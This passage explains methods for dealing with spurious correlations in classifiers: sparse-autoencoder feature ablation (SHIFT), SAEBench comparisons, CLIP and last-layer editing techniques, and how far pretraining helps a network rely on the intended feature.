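IRM also picks the wrong feature if its central assumption is false. Suppose volunteers labelled the second archive partly by the background. The link between bird and label would then vary between the archives, while the link between background and label could stay constant, in which case IRM would keep the background.

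### Removing a feature from inside the network

Another option is to find the part of a trained network that represents the unwanted feature and switch it off. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Gender perfectly predicted the label in the training data, where every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

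Single neurons in such models rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + a constant + an error,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given text. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as feminine pronouns.

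Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person read texts that strongly activate each of these features and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biographies.

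To avoid a separate run for every feature, step 1 uses the slope of the loss, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. It kept 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group, profession |
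|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the same ambiguous biographies that had caused the problem. It helped because the classifier could no longer easily use gender, so profession was the best remaining way to fit the labels. The final classifier came within three points of one trained on balanced labels, without using any labelled conflict cases.

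The person's judgement in step 2 determines which feature the classifier uses. If the task had been to predict gender, the training data would have been the same, but the person would have removed the features for medicine and teaching instead. The judgement also seems to have been good. When Marks and colleagues chose 55 features automatically, using balanced data with gender labels, average accuracy was the same as with the human choices, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

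Someone using SHIFT has to recognise the shortcut when it appears, though they don't have to guess it beforehand. Reading examples for 67 features is manageable, but a larger model may use many more, and some may have no obvious meaning. When Marks and colleagues tried the method on ordinary neurons, they could interpret essentially none of them and gave up. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could remain in what they missed.

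*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the test into an automatic benchmark and compared over 200 autoencoders. For most designs, larger sets of features made it harder to remove the spurious one cleanly, probably because a broad concept such as gender splits into many narrow features, so removing some leaves others in place. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with more features on Gemma-2-2B but showed no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Newer training methods have also had mixed results. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its method removed the spurious feature better than standard training did on Pythia, but on Gemma only when the autoencoder used more than about 110 features at a time.

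Automatic selection can also pick out features the classifier needs along with the spurious ones, a problem that SHIFT avoids. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) looks for spurious features in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It splits the training images by whether the spurious attribute is present and selects the internal features that are more active, on average, when it is. Under complete correlation, the photographs with water are exactly the photographs with waterbirds. The procedure would therefore select features for both webbed feet and waves, and removing them all would damage the classifier.

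Photographs of empty lakes and forests would avoid this, because they vary the background without including a bird. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) uses a similar idea, treating the spurious feature as an extra class. It trains a copy of the network's last layer to recognise that class from labelled examples, then weakens the corresponding connections in the original. Examples of the spurious feature alone are often easy to find for scenery but harder to find for gender, because every photograph of a face also shows whether the person has blond hair.

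### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining on a large dataset could help by making the core feature easy to extract or by making the network more likely to rely on it than on the spurious feature. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

In the biography experiment, the language model's representation contained the information the classifier needed, since a linear layer trained on balanced labels reached 93.0%. But the same kind of layer mostly followed gender when trained on the ambiguous biographies. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained image networks showed the same gap between what they could recognise and what they used. The ERM result of 37.9% on Waterbirds-100 also comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

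Recent work with larger models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of CelebA in which gender matches hair colour in 98% of the training images, and describes a classifier that learns gender instead of hair colour. In the other 2%, the two features conflict, so the classifier had more information than it would under complete correlation. The counterexample method with a teacher also outperformed its rivals when it started from a large pretrained model, which suggests that pretraining had not fully solved the problem.

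Pretraining data can also contain shortcuts. The same 2026 paper uses two ImageNet classes, one of them lifeboats, that a network can partly tell apart by a jet of water. A network pretrained on such images may tend to use the cue that its user wants it to ignore. In other cases, the features it tends to use happen to suit the task, as they did for the best networks in Benoit and colleagues' comparison, but the user cannot tell from the source labels which case applies.

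Pretrained models have been more useful for carrying out a person's instructions. A segmentation model needed only the word "bird" to find the birds in thousands of photographs, and an image editor needed only a sentence to produce most of the face pairs. In both cases, a person had already decided which feature mattered, and the model produced training data based on that decision.

The same tools can test which feature a network uses before anyone relies on it. A practitioner can paste 100 birds from the source images onto the opposite background and count how many predictions change. If 80 change, the network is using the background, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.
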